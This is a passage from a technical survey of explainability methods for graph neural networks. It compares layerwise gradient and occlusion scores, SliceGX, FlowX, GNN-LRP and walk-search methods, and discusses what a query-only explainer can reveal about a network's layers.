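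$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \omega_{ij}^{\ell}} = s_j^{\ell}\, p_{ij}^{\ell}\, h_i^{\ell-1}.$$

Here $h_i^{\ell-1}$ is node $i$'s vector before the layer. The derivative $p_{ij}^{\ell}$ measures how strongly the layer passes that vector to $j$, and the derivative $s_j^{\ell}$ measures how strongly $j$'s new vector affects the output. In the cancelling example, the scores are $1 \times 1 \times 3 = 3$ for layer 1 and $1 \times (-1) \times 3 = -3$ for layer 2, the same as with occlusion.

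He, Mishne and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree for linear GNNs. A signal passes through each layer once, so it can cross a given layer edge at most once. The output therefore changes linearly as that edge's weight goes from 1 to 0, and the slope equals the total drop.

An edge's gradient can differ from the drop caused by removing the edge when one weight applies to every layer. In the earlier toy network, edge 2-3 had a gradient of 6 but a drop of 5. Its layerwise contributions, counting both directions, are 0 in the first layer, 3 in the second and 3 in the third, which add up to the gradient. That sum counts the route 1-2-3-2 twice, once in each of the last two layers, while removing the edge loses the route only once.

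In a linear GNN without bias terms, the contributions of the edges in any one layer add up to the output, as long as a node passing its own value to the next layer also counts as an edge. Removing several of these edges changes the output by the sum of their contributions. Contributions from different layers can't be added, because they describe the same signals at different stages. Each score also combines every route that uses that edge in that layer, and only walk-based methods score each route separately.

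Most real GNNs aren't linear. Many apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a node receives the messages 3 and −2, and ReLU passes on their sum, 1. The gradient method gives the first message a contribution of 3, but removing that message lowers the node's value only from 1 to 0. If the messages are 2 and −3, ReLU returns 0 and both gradients are zero, although removing the −3 would raise the value to 2.

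He, Mishne and colleagues extend their result to ReLU networks by assuming that every ReLU is active independently with the same probability, so that the network behaves like a linear one on average. This assumption is strong because whether a ReLU is active depends on the input and on other parts of the network.

They therefore also tested trained networks. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on a synthetic task, they found that layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion were very similar in all four layers. They then trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight real datasets, five for classifying nodes and three for classifying graphs. They compared the two sets of scores by cosine similarity, averaged over test examples and layers, and concluded that gradients approximate occlusion across architectures and depths.

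An average can hide large errors for single messages, such as a message whose removal switches a ReLU on or off. Three of the trained networks also did no better than chance, namely the five-layer GAT on PROTEINS and the four- and five-layer GATs on Graph-SST2, a dataset of sentences. The results support using gradients to find candidate messages quickly, but it is sensible to check the most important ones by removing them.

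### SliceGX

In *SliceGX*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask what the network would predict if it stopped early. Their method explains predictions for single nodes. It divides an $L$-layer GNN into its message-passing layers and its predictor, the final part that turns a node's vector into a label. The slice at layer $l$ is the first $l$ layers followed directly by the original predictor. In the cancelling example, the slice at layer 1 outputs 5 and the full network outputs 2, so comparing them shows that the second layer changed the result.

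An explanation at layer $l$ is a connected subgraph of the input. It contains a limited number of explanatory nodes, which are supposed to account for the prediction, and connecting nodes on the paths between them and the target. The subgraph must meet one of two conditions:

- Factual: the full network and the slice both predict the original label on the whole graph, and both still predict it on the subgraph alone.
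- Counterfactual: the full network and the slice both predict the original label on the whole graph, and both predict a different label once the subgraph's edges are gone.

These conditions are meant to keep the explanation faithful to the original model. The predictor was trained on vectors from the last layer, so it may handle vectors from an earlier layer incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues considered retraining it for each slice but decided against it because that could change the behaviour they want to explain. Requiring the same label from both models rules out some of these errors, but the slice could still produce that label for a different reason.

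Many subgraphs can meet the conditions, so SliceGX ranks them with a two-part quality measure. The first part counts the nodes that have a strong influence link with at least one explanatory node. SliceGX measures influence with derivatives, which give how much a small change at one node alters another node's vector. The second part counts the nodes whose vectors differ from an explanatory node's vector by more than a threshold. In one seven-node graph, three explanatory nodes cover all seven nodes by influence and six by difference. A weight balances the two parts, and results were best when influence got 60% to 80% of the total.

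This measure scores coverage of the graph, not effect on the prediction. The algorithm adds explanatory nodes in pairs, choosing those that raise the measure most, and only then checks whether the resulting subgraph is factual or counterfactual. If the check fails, it swaps nodes, and if no swap works, it returns the whole $l$-hop neighbourhood. Zhu and colleagues prove that a subgraph built this way can reach at least half the best possible quality under their measure, but this guarantee doesn't extend to faithfulness.

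The SliceGX experiments used three-layer GCNs on six datasets, with 100 nodes explained in each. Fidelity+ is the drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the explanation, so higher is better. Fidelity− is the drop after keeping only the explanation, so lower is better. FlowX, one of the comparison methods, scores message flows.

| Dataset | SliceGX, Fidelity+ | Best other | SliceGX, Fidelity− | Best other |
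|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (artificial) | 0.692 | 0.468 (FlowX) | 0.067 | 0.358 (GraphMask) |
| Tree-Cycles (artificial) | 0.805 | 0.701 (SubgraphX) | 0 | 0.028 (GraphMask) |
| Cora (research papers) | 0.712 | 0.643 (FlowX) | 0.053 | 0.100 (SubgraphX) |
| YelpChi (reviews) | 0.501 | 0.348 (PGExplainer) | 0.129 | 0.241 (FlowX) |

SliceGX also scored best on the other two datasets. It was faster than the other methods and one of only three that could handle a graph of 1.6 million Amazon products within 24 hours.

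The explanations were large, though. The researchers allowed each one to include 5% of the graph's nodes, which is 135 nodes in Cora and 43 in Tree-Cycles. A node in a binary tree has at most 21 others within three hops, not counting the attached cycles. An explanation in Tree-Cycles could therefore often include the node's entire receptive field, so a perfect Fidelity− of 0 would be unsurprising.

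The table also covers only explanations of the final layer. For earlier layers, Zhu and colleagues compared SliceGX with GraphMask and FlowX, and SliceGX again scored better. But they measured fidelity on the slices' predictions, and, as they note, GraphMask explains only the model's final prediction. GraphMask identifies which messages in layer 1 matter to the final output, while SliceGX identifies which part of the input matters to a prediction made after layer 1.

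### Access and size of the output

None of these methods works with strict black-box access. The table shows what each one needs and what it returns for a three-layer network run on a graph with 30 undirected edges. Each edge carries a message in both directions in every layer, so there are 180 layer edges.

| Method | Access needed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Single mask on the input edges | Gradients, or a way to set edge weights | 30 scores |
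| GraphMask | Hidden vectors, messages, gradients and a dataset for training | 180 gates |
| Layerwise occlusion | A way to block one message in one layer | 180 signed scores |
| Layerwise gradients | Weights, or software that can compute gradients through the model | 180 signed scores |
| SliceGX | Vectors after each layer, their derivatives and a way to run the predictor early | Up to three subgraphs |

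Layerwise occlusion comes closest to black-box access because it requires no weights or gradients, but an ordinary query can't block a message in only one layer. It also needs 180 extra runs of the network, while a single backward pass gives all the layerwise gradients. GraphMask is slow to train, with each step taking up to twice as long as a training step for the GNN itself, but it can then explain new graphs without retraining.

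Zhu and colleagues say SliceGX treats the GNN as a black box because it needs no knowledge of how each layer works. They use the term loosely, since a model that returns only its final predictions does not provide the vectors and derivatives that SliceGX needs.

With $L$ layers, scoring every layer edge takes $L$ times as many scores as scoring each direction of each input edge once. For a single node's prediction, many of these scores are zero, because only messages to the target node matter in the last layer. GraphMask shortens the explanation further by closing most gates, but its gates don't show whether a message raised or lowered the output. SliceGX's output, one small graph per layer, is the easiest to read, but it doesn't score layer edges. Its subgraph for layer 2 either includes an edge or leaves it out, so it can't show that the edge's two messages cancel.

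### Layer-wise output for debugging

In *GNN Explainers 2.0*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Khan argues that explanations of final predictions are too limited for debugging and accountability. He calls for layer-wise provenance, a record of how the input changes through the network, so that data scientists can find where an error began. The abstract presents SliceGX, which Khan co-authored, as an example of this approach.

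Zhu and colleagues describe three questions a developer might ask about a wrong prediction: at which layer it first appeared, which part of the graph caused it, and how that part's influence spread through later layers. In their case study, a three-layer GCN labelled a fraudulent review as benign. The slices at layers 1 and 2 predicted fraud, and the error appeared at layer 3. Comparing the subgraphs for layers 2 and 3 pointed to a benign review three hops away. The researchers suggest adjusting the third layer or using a two-layer network.

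An explanation of the final output alone wouldn't provide this useful information. However, the first two slices predict fraud while the full network predicts "benign", so under SliceGX's conditions they can't have explanations for the label "benign". The subgraphs for those layers presumably explain the slices' predictions of fraud instead. The original predictor may also have classified the earlier vectors correctly by luck. Blocking the third-layer messages that carry the distant review's signal would be a more direct test, because it leaves the rest of the network in place.

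One corrected prediction wouldn't justify removing a layer either, since the third layer may fix more errors than it causes. A developer would need to retrain the network and compare its accuracy on many nodes.

Layer-wise output is most useful to people who can change the model. A developer who learns that two layers send large messages that cancel can retrain one of them. A chemist who wants to know which atoms affect a prediction has less use for this information, because changing the molecule would not separate the two messages. Accountability can require either kind of explanation. Someone challenging a fraud label mainly needs to know which reviews affected it, while an auditor checking why the system makes such errors may need to see the layers.

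## Scoring the walks along which messages travel

Even a separate score for each edge in each layer combines all the routes that use that edge. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a congested road junction, where traffic enters by two roads and leaves by two others. Scores for the four roads show how busy each one is, but a planner who wants to build an overpass needs to know which entrance feeds which exit. In a two-layer GNN, the entrances would be edges in layer 1 and the exits edges in layer 2. Both ways of pairing them would use the same four edges, so only a score for each complete route can tell the pairings apart.

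### Counting message flows

A message flow, or walk, is a route through the computation graph from a node's input features to a final vector. In a network with $L$ layers, it is a list of $L + 1$ nodes, where each node after the first is either a neighbour of the previous node or the same node again. A repeated node keeps its own value for one layer. In the three-layer toy network, 1-2-3-2 and 1-1-2-3 are both flows.

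Suppose every node has four neighbours and also keeps its own value. Five layer edges then lead into each node in each layer, so 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 flows end at each node after three layers. On a graph of 30 such nodes, a three-layer network has 450 layer edges and 3,750 flows. Each extra layer adds 150 layer edges but multiplies the number of flows by five.

In a linear GNN, the output is a sum over flows. He and Mishne expand the layers one at a time and write the output at node $v$ as

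$$z_v = \sum_{(j_0, \dots, j_L = v)} \left[\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\partial h_{j_\ell}^{\ell}}{\partial h_{j_{\ell-1}}^{\ell-1}}\right] h_{j_0}^{0}.$$

Each derivative measures how strongly one layer passes a node's vector on to the next node of the walk. A flow's contribution is the starting node's features multiplied by all the derivatives along the way. In the earlier two-layer network whose messages cancel, three flows end at $v$:

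| Flow | What happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $v$-$v$-$v$ | $v$ keeps its own feature | 2 |
| $u$-$v$-$v$ | $u$ sends its feature in layer 1 | 3 |
| $u$-$u$-$v$ | $u$ sends its feature in layer 2 | −3 |

They add up to the output, 2. In the three-layer toy network, 13 flows start at node 1 and each contributes 1, so the output is 13. Eight never cross edge 2-3, four cross it once and one crosses it twice. These counts give the earlier expression $8 + 4w + w^2$ for a mask on that edge.

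In the simplest linear networks, scoring whole walks adds little to scoring their starting nodes. If every edge in a layer applies the same weights and the network treats a node's own value like a neighbour's, all walks from the same node to the same output contribute equally. Their contributions differ when the network treats a node's own value separately, as in the table, or scales messages by degree. ReLUs also make contributions differ because they let a signal through on some walks and block it on others.

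### Passing relevance back along a walk

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores walks in non-linear networks. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that produced it. A neuron here is one of the numbers in a node's vector, and its relevance is its share of the output.

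To score one walk, GNN-LRP starts at the walk's last node and works back. At each node $K$, it divides every neuron's relevance among all the inputs to that neuron, in proportion to how much each contributed. It then keeps only the part that belongs to the previous node on the walk, $J$, and continues from there. For a GCN, the rule is

$$R_{jK\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_{i} c_{ik}}\; R_{k\dots}, \qquad c_{jk} = \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \big(w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk})\big).$$

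Here $c_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ in node $J$ to neuron $k$ in node $K$, and the denominator sums over every neuron that feeds into $k$. The contribution depends on the edge weight $\lambda_{JK}$, the neuron's value $h_j$ and the network's weight $w_{jk}$ between the two neurons. GNN-LRP adds up the relevance of the neurons in the walk's first node to get a single score.

Raising $\gamma$ makes positive weights count for more. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives 3 through a positive weight and −2 through a negative one. With $\gamma = 0$, the inputs' shares of the relevance are 3 and −2. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive input counts double, so the shares are 6/4 and −2/4, or 1.5 and −0.5. Both pairs add up to 1, but the second avoids large scores of opposite sign, which can build up over many layers and make an explanation noisy.

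Schnake and colleagues derive walk scores from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a sum of terms built from its derivatives. The input graph enters a GNN once in every layer, so edge weights multiply one another, and a first derivative can't isolate these products. For networks of ReLUs without biases, they prove that if the expansion starts from a graph whose edge weights are close to zero, only terms with exactly $L$ edges remain. These terms add up to the output. The term for edges $E_1, \dots, E_L$ is

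$$R = \frac{1}{\alpha!}\, \frac{\partial^L f}{\partial \lambda_{E_1} \cdots \partial \lambda_{E_L}}\, \lambda_{E_1} \cdots \lambda_{E_L},$$

where $\alpha!$ corrects for repeated edges. In the toy network, the walk 1-2-3-2 contributes $ab^2$ to the output, where $a$ is the weight of edge 1-2 and $b$ the weight of edge 2-3. The third derivative, once for $a$ and twice for $b$, is 2. Edge 2-3 occurs twice, so $\alpha! = 2$, and the term equals 1, the walk's contribution.

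A Taylor term ignores the order of the edges. The walks 1-1-2-1 and 1-2-1-1 use the same edges, so they share one term, although the signal leaves node 1 in the second layer on one walk and in the first layer on the other. GNN-LRP scores the two walks separately. With $\gamma = 0$, its scores are the Taylor terms divided among their walks, a version that Schnake and colleagues call GNN-GI. With a larger $\gamma$, the scores no longer correspond exactly to the expansion.

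These "higher-order" explanations show how edges work together along one walk, but not whether the effect of one node's features depends on another's. Suppose a neuron adds a 1 from each of two neighbours, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Either neighbour alone produces 0, and together they produce 1. The rule above has no term for the constant, so it gives each neighbour's walk half of the relevance, the same as if the two contributed independently. A pair score such as the Shapley-Taylor index would show the joint effect.

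### What the walk scores add

Schnake and colleagues first tested GNN-LRP on artificial graphs that a two-layer network classified by how they had grown. In a graph of the type with a few highly connected nodes, the walks that passed through or stayed at one of those nodes scored highest.

They then compared explainers by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order each explanation ranked them and averaging the network's output over the steps. A good explanation ranks first the nodes that raise the output, so a higher average is better. Each of the "LRP node scores" in the table is the sum of the scores of all walks that start at that node, so comparing them with GNN-LRP isolates what the walks contribute.

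| Network | Random order | LRP node scores | GNNExplainer | GNN-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, artificial graphs | 0.75 | 2.29 | 2.65 | 2.72 |
| GIN, artificial graphs | 1.39 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Spectral network, artificial graphs | 0.04 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 2.29 |
| GCN, sentiment of sentences | 15.27 | 19.58 | 20.23 | 20.05 |
| VGG-16, photographs as pixel grids | 7.90 | 13.18 | not tested | 14.04 |

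The walks improved the result in every row. GNNExplainer did slightly better on sentences, although GNN-LRP did better on the same data in the reverse test, which removes nodes while trying to keep the output unchanged. Both tests change whole nodes, so they show that the walk scores add up to useful predictions about subgraphs, but they can't show that any single walk's score is right.

GOAt, another decomposition method, uses the same walks but divides them differently. As He and Mishne describe it, GOAt expands the output into a sum of products, each following one signal from neuron to neuron. In a three-layer network, such a product has up to ten different factors: one input feature, three edge entries, three network weights and three factors for whether a ReLU let the signal through. GOAt gives each factor an equal share. An edge's score is the sum of its shares over all products that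 contain it, so the explanation doesn't show separate walks. GOAt also corrects for biases and for the fact that the ReLU factors depend on the others. He and Mishne point out that algorithms for LRP could also compute GOAt's scores.

### FlowX

Gui and colleagues treat the flows as players in a cooperative game and use the Shapley formula to divide the output among them. But the only way to remove a flow is to remove a layer edge, which they call a message carrier, and this also stops every other flow that uses it.

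FlowX therefore puts all the layer edges in a random order and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it records the change in the output and divides it equally among the flows that have just disappeared. When no edges remain, every flow has received one score. FlowX then repeats the procedure with new random orders, and Gui and colleagues find that 50 rounds are enough for stable results. For a three-layer network on a graph with 30 nodes and 30 undirected edges, this takes 13,500 runs, including those for the edges by which nodes keep their own values.

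The equal division introduces an error that more rounds don't remove. In the cancelling example, $u$-$v$-$v$ contributes 3 and $v$-$v$-$v$ contributes 2, and these would also be their Shapley values. But the two flows share the step in which $v$ keeps its value in layer 2. In a third of the orders, FlowX removes that step before either flow has disappeared, so the output drops by 5 and each flow gets 2.5. Averaged over all orders, the flows get about 2.83 and 2.17, so the method understates the difference between them.

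FlowX has an optional learning step that adapts the scores to find either necessary flows, whose removal changes the prediction, or sufficient flows, which preserve it on their own. It stores a separate average for each position in the removal order and learns a weight for each position, shared by every flow in the graph. It then adds up the flow scores on each layer edge, turns the totals into a mask and runs the network with it. A penalty keeps the share of selected layer edges near a chosen level. After this training, the scores no longer approximate Shapley values, because the weights depend on the goal.

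The training also can't check individual flows, because the network responds only to the totals on layer edges. At the road junction, swapping which entrance feeds which exit would leave every total the same, so any evidence for the pairing has to come from the initial sampling.

Gui and colleagues compared FlowX with ten other methods on nine datasets. With GINs, removing the selection made by FlowX's version for necessary flows lowered the prediction most, whatever the selection's size. The version for sufficient flows preserved the prediction best on nearly all datasets, but a method based on reinforcement learning did better on sentences. They converted every explanation to edge scores for these comparisons, so the results are little evidence of whether the flows themselves were right.

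Two other experiments test flows more directly. One uses artificial road maps of 20 junctions, where the network has to decide whether more car or bike routes cross the busiest junction. Each map has three known true routes, and flow-based methods found them while selecting the smallest share of items. But this measure favours flows. If the three routes cover six of the 19 roads, a perfect edge explanation selects 32% of the edges, while a perfect flow explanation selects about 1% of several hundred flows.

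The other experiment tested FlowMask, which keeps GNNExplainer's training goal but learns a score for each flow. FlowMask clearly beat GNNExplainer on seven of the nine datasets for necessity and did better on six for sufficiency. Gui and colleagues attribute the gain to the finer detail of flows. But FlowMask, unlike GNNExplainer, also applies a different mask in each layer, so the gain may come from the separate masks. A mask with one learned weight per layer edge would have been the right comparison.

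### Searching for the best walk

Scoring every walk soon becomes impractical, but a user often wants only the few most important ones. If each step of a walk multiplied its score by a single positive number, a standard method would find the best walk quickly. It works backwards from the output and, at each node in each layer, keeps only the best route from there to the output. Discarding the other routes is safe because the earlier steps of the walk multiply all of them by the same amount.

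This argument fails for GNNs because their nodes hold several numbers. Suppose node $c$ holds the vector (1, 1), to which node $a$ contributed (1, −1) and node $b$ contributed (0, 2). In the layer above $c$, node $p$ passes on three times the first number, and node $q$ passes on twice the second. ReLUs can cause this difference even though $p$ and $q$ use the same weights.

| Walk | Score |
|---|---|
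| $a$-$c$-$p$ | 3 |
| $b$-$c$-$p$ | 0 |
| $a$-$c$-$q$ | −2 |
| $b$-$c$-$q$ | 4 |

At $c$, the route through $p$ looks better because it carries 3 in total and the route through $q$ carries 2. A search that keeps only $p$ then returns $a$-$c$-$p$ and misses the best walk, $b$-$c$-$q$.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues recognise this problem in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023). They give an exact search for walks from neuron to neuron, where each step does involve a single number, and an approximate search, AMP-ave, for walks from node to node. AMP-ave adds up the relevance of all the neurons in a node and keeps the route with the largest total. This gives the right answer if the neurons in a node pass their relevance further back in similar proportions. They found these proportions fairly similar on four datasets, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8.

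AMP-ave found most of the best walks when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2, but its accuracy was low at $\gamma = 0$. On small artificial graphs, it found the top walk in 0.003 seconds, compared with 15.9 seconds for scoring all walks.

He and Mishne treat the task as finding the longest path in a layered graph without cycles, with a path's score as its length. Their search visits the layers from top to bottom. At each node, it scores the partial walk for every incoming arrow and keeps the best one, together with the product of the derivatives along it. They state that this finds the best node-level walk exactly, which is true if each node holds one number, but not in general. Because the search keeps only one partial walk per node and layer, it would make the same mistake at $c$.

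### The infection task

To compare the two searches, He and Mishne used a task in which the important paths are known. They generated random directed graphs of 1,000 people, 50 of them infected, and trained a four-layer GNN to predict how many steps separate each person from the nearest infected one. The classes run from 0 for an infected person to 5 for a person five or more steps away. The network got every answer right on the test graph.

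The label depends on the shortest path from an infected person, which an ordinary graph search can find without using the GNN. He and Mishne left out people in the last class, whose infection source is out of the network's reach, and people with several equally short paths, so each remaining person has a single true path. He and Mishne's search method recovered it in 99.07% of cases and AMP-ave in 91.12%, at about the same speed. In one example, AMP-ave chose a wrong step in the third layer.

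These percentages measure agreement with the task, not whether the search found the highest-scoring walk. A person has about four incoming edges in these graphs, so only about 625 walks lead to each target in four layers. Scoring all of them would have been easy and would have shown whether the search was exact. The true path is also only part of the reason for an answer. To predict a distance of 3, the network must also determine that nobody within two steps is infected, and no walk from the infected person carries that information.

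The comparison puts AMP-ave at a disadvantage because it used plain gradients, which correspond to $\gamma = 0$. The two methods are also more similar than their results. When $\gamma = 0$ and the network uses ReLU without biases, the total that AMP-ave compares at each node equals the partial walk score that He and Mishne compare. The gap may therefore come from how they implemented AMP-ave. For example, they may have averaged derivatives without including the nodes' hidden values.

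Xiong and colleagues had used a different infection task, in which a simulated disease spreads for four steps and infects each contact with a probability of 60%. The simulation records who infected whom, so the true infection chains are known here too. With the recommended settings for $\gamma$, which fall from 3 to 0 across the layers, AMP-ave's five best walks included the true chain in 94.22% of cases, close to the result of a detector that knew the infection probabilities.

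### FSX and the open question

FSX, the 2026 method that combines message passing with a cooperative game, uses the word "flow" differently, to mean one message from $u$ to $v$ in one layer, which is a layer edge and not a walk. FSX weakens each message and scores it by the absolute change in the output. If it blocks the message completely, the score is the absolute value of the layerwise occlusion score. The algorithm runs the network once for every layer edge, although Feng and colleagues describe the analysis as a single forward pass.

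FSX keeps the 20% of layer edges with the largest changes. Adding up an edge's changes over the layers gives it one weight in the input graph but discards the order of the messages. A message from node 1 to node 2 in the first layer and one from node 2 to node 3 in the second form a route from node 1 to node 3. If the layers are swapped, they don't, because the message from node 2 leaves before the signal from node 1 arrives. Adding up the changes produces the same subgraph with the same weights in both cases.

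FSX also loses the sign. In the cancelling example, the changes are 3 and 3, so the edge from $u$ to $v$ gets a weight of 6 even though removing it doesn't affect the output. The weight shows that the network uses the edge, but not that the messages cancel.

In the game on the resulting subgraph, a coalition's value is $g(I) \times f$, where $f$ is the GNN's output on the coalition, $I$ is the total weight of its edges, and $g$ rises from 0 to 1 as $I$ grows. FSX adds nodes in 100 random orders and averages each node's effect on this value, giving more weight to coalitions with a large $I$. When $u$ joins $v$ in the cancelling example, $g$ rises, so $u$ gets credit even though the output stays at 2.

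Feng and colleagues report that, on two datasets of molecules and two of texts, FSX was faster than FlowX, GraphEXT and two edge-mask methods, and that its selections mattered more to the prediction. They didn't test a version without the message weights, so the results don't show how much those weights help. They also claim that the advantage was greatest on synthetic datasets, but their experiments included none.

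FSX needs access to the messages, so it does not answer the question Bui and colleagues left open about explainers that only query the GNN. Even with that access, it drops the layer numbers before the game begins and has no rule about distance.

Multiplying by $g$ can even create joint effects that the network's depth rules out. Suppose two parts of a graph are too far apart to interact. Each has an edge weight of 1 and an output of 1, and the outputs add up to 2. If $g$ is 0.5 for a weight of 1 and 0.73 for a weight of 2, each part is worth 0.5 by itself, but together they are worth 1.46. The extra 0.46 counts as a joint effect in the game, although the two parts don't interact in the GNN.

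## What queries can and cannot reveal about the layers

FlowX, GNN-LRP, GraphMask and FSX all need access to the network's internals. An explainer that only submits inputs and reads outputs can't replace them, however many queries it makes, because two networks can produce the same output for every input and still pass different messages.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose each node's feature is a single number, and let $x$ be the list of these numbers. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else, so $Ax$ gives each node the sum of its neighbours' values. Layer 1 of network P adds this sum to each node's own value, which multiplies $x$ by $I + A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Layer 2 subtracts the sum of the neighbours' updated values, which multiplies the result by $I - A$. Network Q applies the same two layers in the opposite order.

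$$\text{P: } (I - A)(I + A)x = (I - A^2)x \qquad\quad \text{Q: } (I + A)(I - A)x = (I - A^2)x$$

The outputs are the same on every graph, whatever the features. On the path 1-2-3 with features 3, 2 and 1, the values change as follows.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| P after layer 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Q after layer 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both after layer 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

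Every layer-1 message in P has the opposite sign in Q. For example, the message from node 2 to node 1 is 2 in P and −2 in Q. But the effects of these messages on the output don't all change sign, because the networks also differ in layer 2. The next table shows contributions to the output at node 1, calculated with the layerwise formula from He, Mishne and colleagues. With two layers, each layer-1 step belongs to only one walk that ends at node 1, so the step and the walk have the same contribution.

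| Step in layer 1 | Whole walk | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 2 sends to node 1 | 2-1-1 | 2 | −2 |
| Node 2 keeps its value | 2-2-1 | −2 | 2 |
| Node 1 sends to node 2 | 1-2-1 | −3 | −3 |
| Node 1 keeps its value | 1-1-1 | 3 | 3 |
| Node 3 sends to node 2 | 3-2-1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | −1 | −1 |

For a graph-level prediction that sums the final values, the contributions also change in size. The layer-1 message from node 2 to node 1 then contributes 0 in P and −4 in Q.

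No query-only explainer can be mechanistically faithful to both P and Q. Its explanation depends only on the answers it receives, and both networks give it the same answers, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. It therefore has to explain both networks in the same way. If its explanation is that node 2's first message to node 1 raises the output at node 1, it is right about P but wrong about Q.

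An outsider who knows the network's design may still be unable to work out from queries what each layer does. Suppose the outsider knows that there are two layers and that each adds some multiple of the neighbours' sum, $c_1$ in the first layer and $c_2$ in the second. The output is then $x + (c_1 + c_2)Ax + c_1c_2A^2x$. From queries, the outsider can learn that the two multiples add up to 0 and have a product of −1, so one is 1 and the other is −1, but can't learn which comes first.

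Gradients with respect to the inputs can't distinguish P from Q either, because the two networks compute the same function. GNNExplainer needs more than black-box access but still can't tell them apart. Its mask applies the same edge weights in both layers, which replaces $A$ with a weighted matrix $A_w$, so both networks compute $(I - A_w^2)x$. Someone who can act on a single layer can distinguish them in one run. With the messages in layer 1 switched off, P returns $(I - A)x$ and Q returns $(I + A)x$.

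P and Q are linear, unlike most real networks. If a ReLU follows layer 1, Q's values of −2 and −1 become 0 and its final values become 1, 1 and 0, so a query can tell the two networks apart. But networks with ReLUs can reproduce P and Q exactly if each node stores the positive and negative parts of its value as two separate numbers and the next layer subtracts one from the other. For some networks, there may be no other network with the same architecture that gives the same outputs through different layer computations, but inferring the layers from the outputs would require knowing the architecture and proving that no such network exists.

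### Estimating how far signals travel

Queries can provide evidence about a network's range. If the network returns an output for each node, a user can change one node's features, leave the edges alone and see which outputs change. In the three-layer toy network from the first section, changing node 1 on a long path affects only the outputs of nodes 1 to 4. If information moves only through messages, an effect $d$ hops away proves that the network has at least $d$ layers.

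The absence of an effect proves much less. A ReLU may block the signal on the tested input but let it through on another. Signals can also cancel out. In P, the output at node 1 of the three-node path is always minus node 3's feature, so it responds to a node two hops away but not to node 1 itself or its direct neighbour, node 2. A tester who moved outwards and stopped at the first distance without an effect would underestimate the range.

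Weak effects can disappear when the model rounds its outputs. *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2025) builds on a finding that a pixel's influence in image networks falls very steeply with distance inside the theoretical receptive field, and develops the same idea for GNNs. A finite number of tests can therefore give a lower bound on the number of layers, but not an upper bound.

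The number of layers may also say little about the distances that matter. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, measure range as an average distance, weighted by influence. For single-number features, the range at node $u$ is

$$\hat\rho_u = \frac{\sum_v \left|\partial F_u / \partial x_v\right| \, d(u,v)}{\sum_v \left|\partial F_u / \partial x_v\right|},$$

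where $F_u$ is the output at $u$ and $d(u,v)$ is the distance between the two nodes. For node 1 in the toy network, the influences of nodes 1 to 4 are 4, 5, 3 and 1. The range is (0 × 4 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 13, or about 1.1 hops, although the furthest signal comes from three hops away.

Trained networks show the same pattern. On two tasks with peptides (short chains of amino acids), message-passing networks had a range of about one hop. On a task of labelling image regions, their range was two to three hops, while models with global attention had a range of about ten. Bamberger and colleagues trained networks on a task whose true range was known to be 1.33 hops, although each target depended on nodes up to five hops away. The networks with enough layers came close to the true range.

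These averages suggest that an explainer enforcing the exact layer limit would often exclude nodes that have little influence anyway, although distant nodes may still have occasional effects.

Bamberger and colleagues used gradients, but an outsider could estimate the same average by changing each feature slightly. For a graph of 30 nodes with ten features each, this takes 301 queries. The estimate can be misleading if the model adapts to each graph. *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize Over Architecture?* (2026) examines GraphAny, which combines linear models that fit their weights to each graph's features and known labels. Changing one node's features can alter these weights and therefore the predictions for distant nodes, even though no message travels that far. The paper found that the range measured from inputs and outputs alone is uninformative for such models. It instead measures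 the range with the weights held fixed, which requires access to the model.

A graph-level prediction has only one output, so distance can't be inferred from the effect of a single node, and the test has to look for joint effects of two nodes. With feature masking and an additive readout, a joint effect at a distance of $d$ hops implies at least $d/2$ layers. With any other readout, the joint effect may come from the readout itself, and queries can't show where the two signals met. Bamberger and colleagues define a graph-level range that uses second derivatives, but for their real graph-level tasks they measured the node vectors before pooling. This took much less computation and isolated the message-passing layers, but it again requires access to the network's internals.

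### Implementation invariance

If P and Q always give the same output, it may be a mistake to want different explanations for them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose an axiom called implementation invariance, under which two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs must have identical scores for their input features. They reason that such scores divide credit for the output among the inputs, a task defined without reference to how the network works. They add that training can reach either of two equivalent sets of weights depending on its random starting point, which shouldn't affect the explanation.

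*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explicitly states that the scores should ignore architecture. Black-box explainers satisfy this axiom automatically because they use no details of the implementation, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out. Shapley and Myerson values therefore satisfy it too, as long as the explainer doesn't use $L$.

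Methods that work backwards through the layers can violate the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

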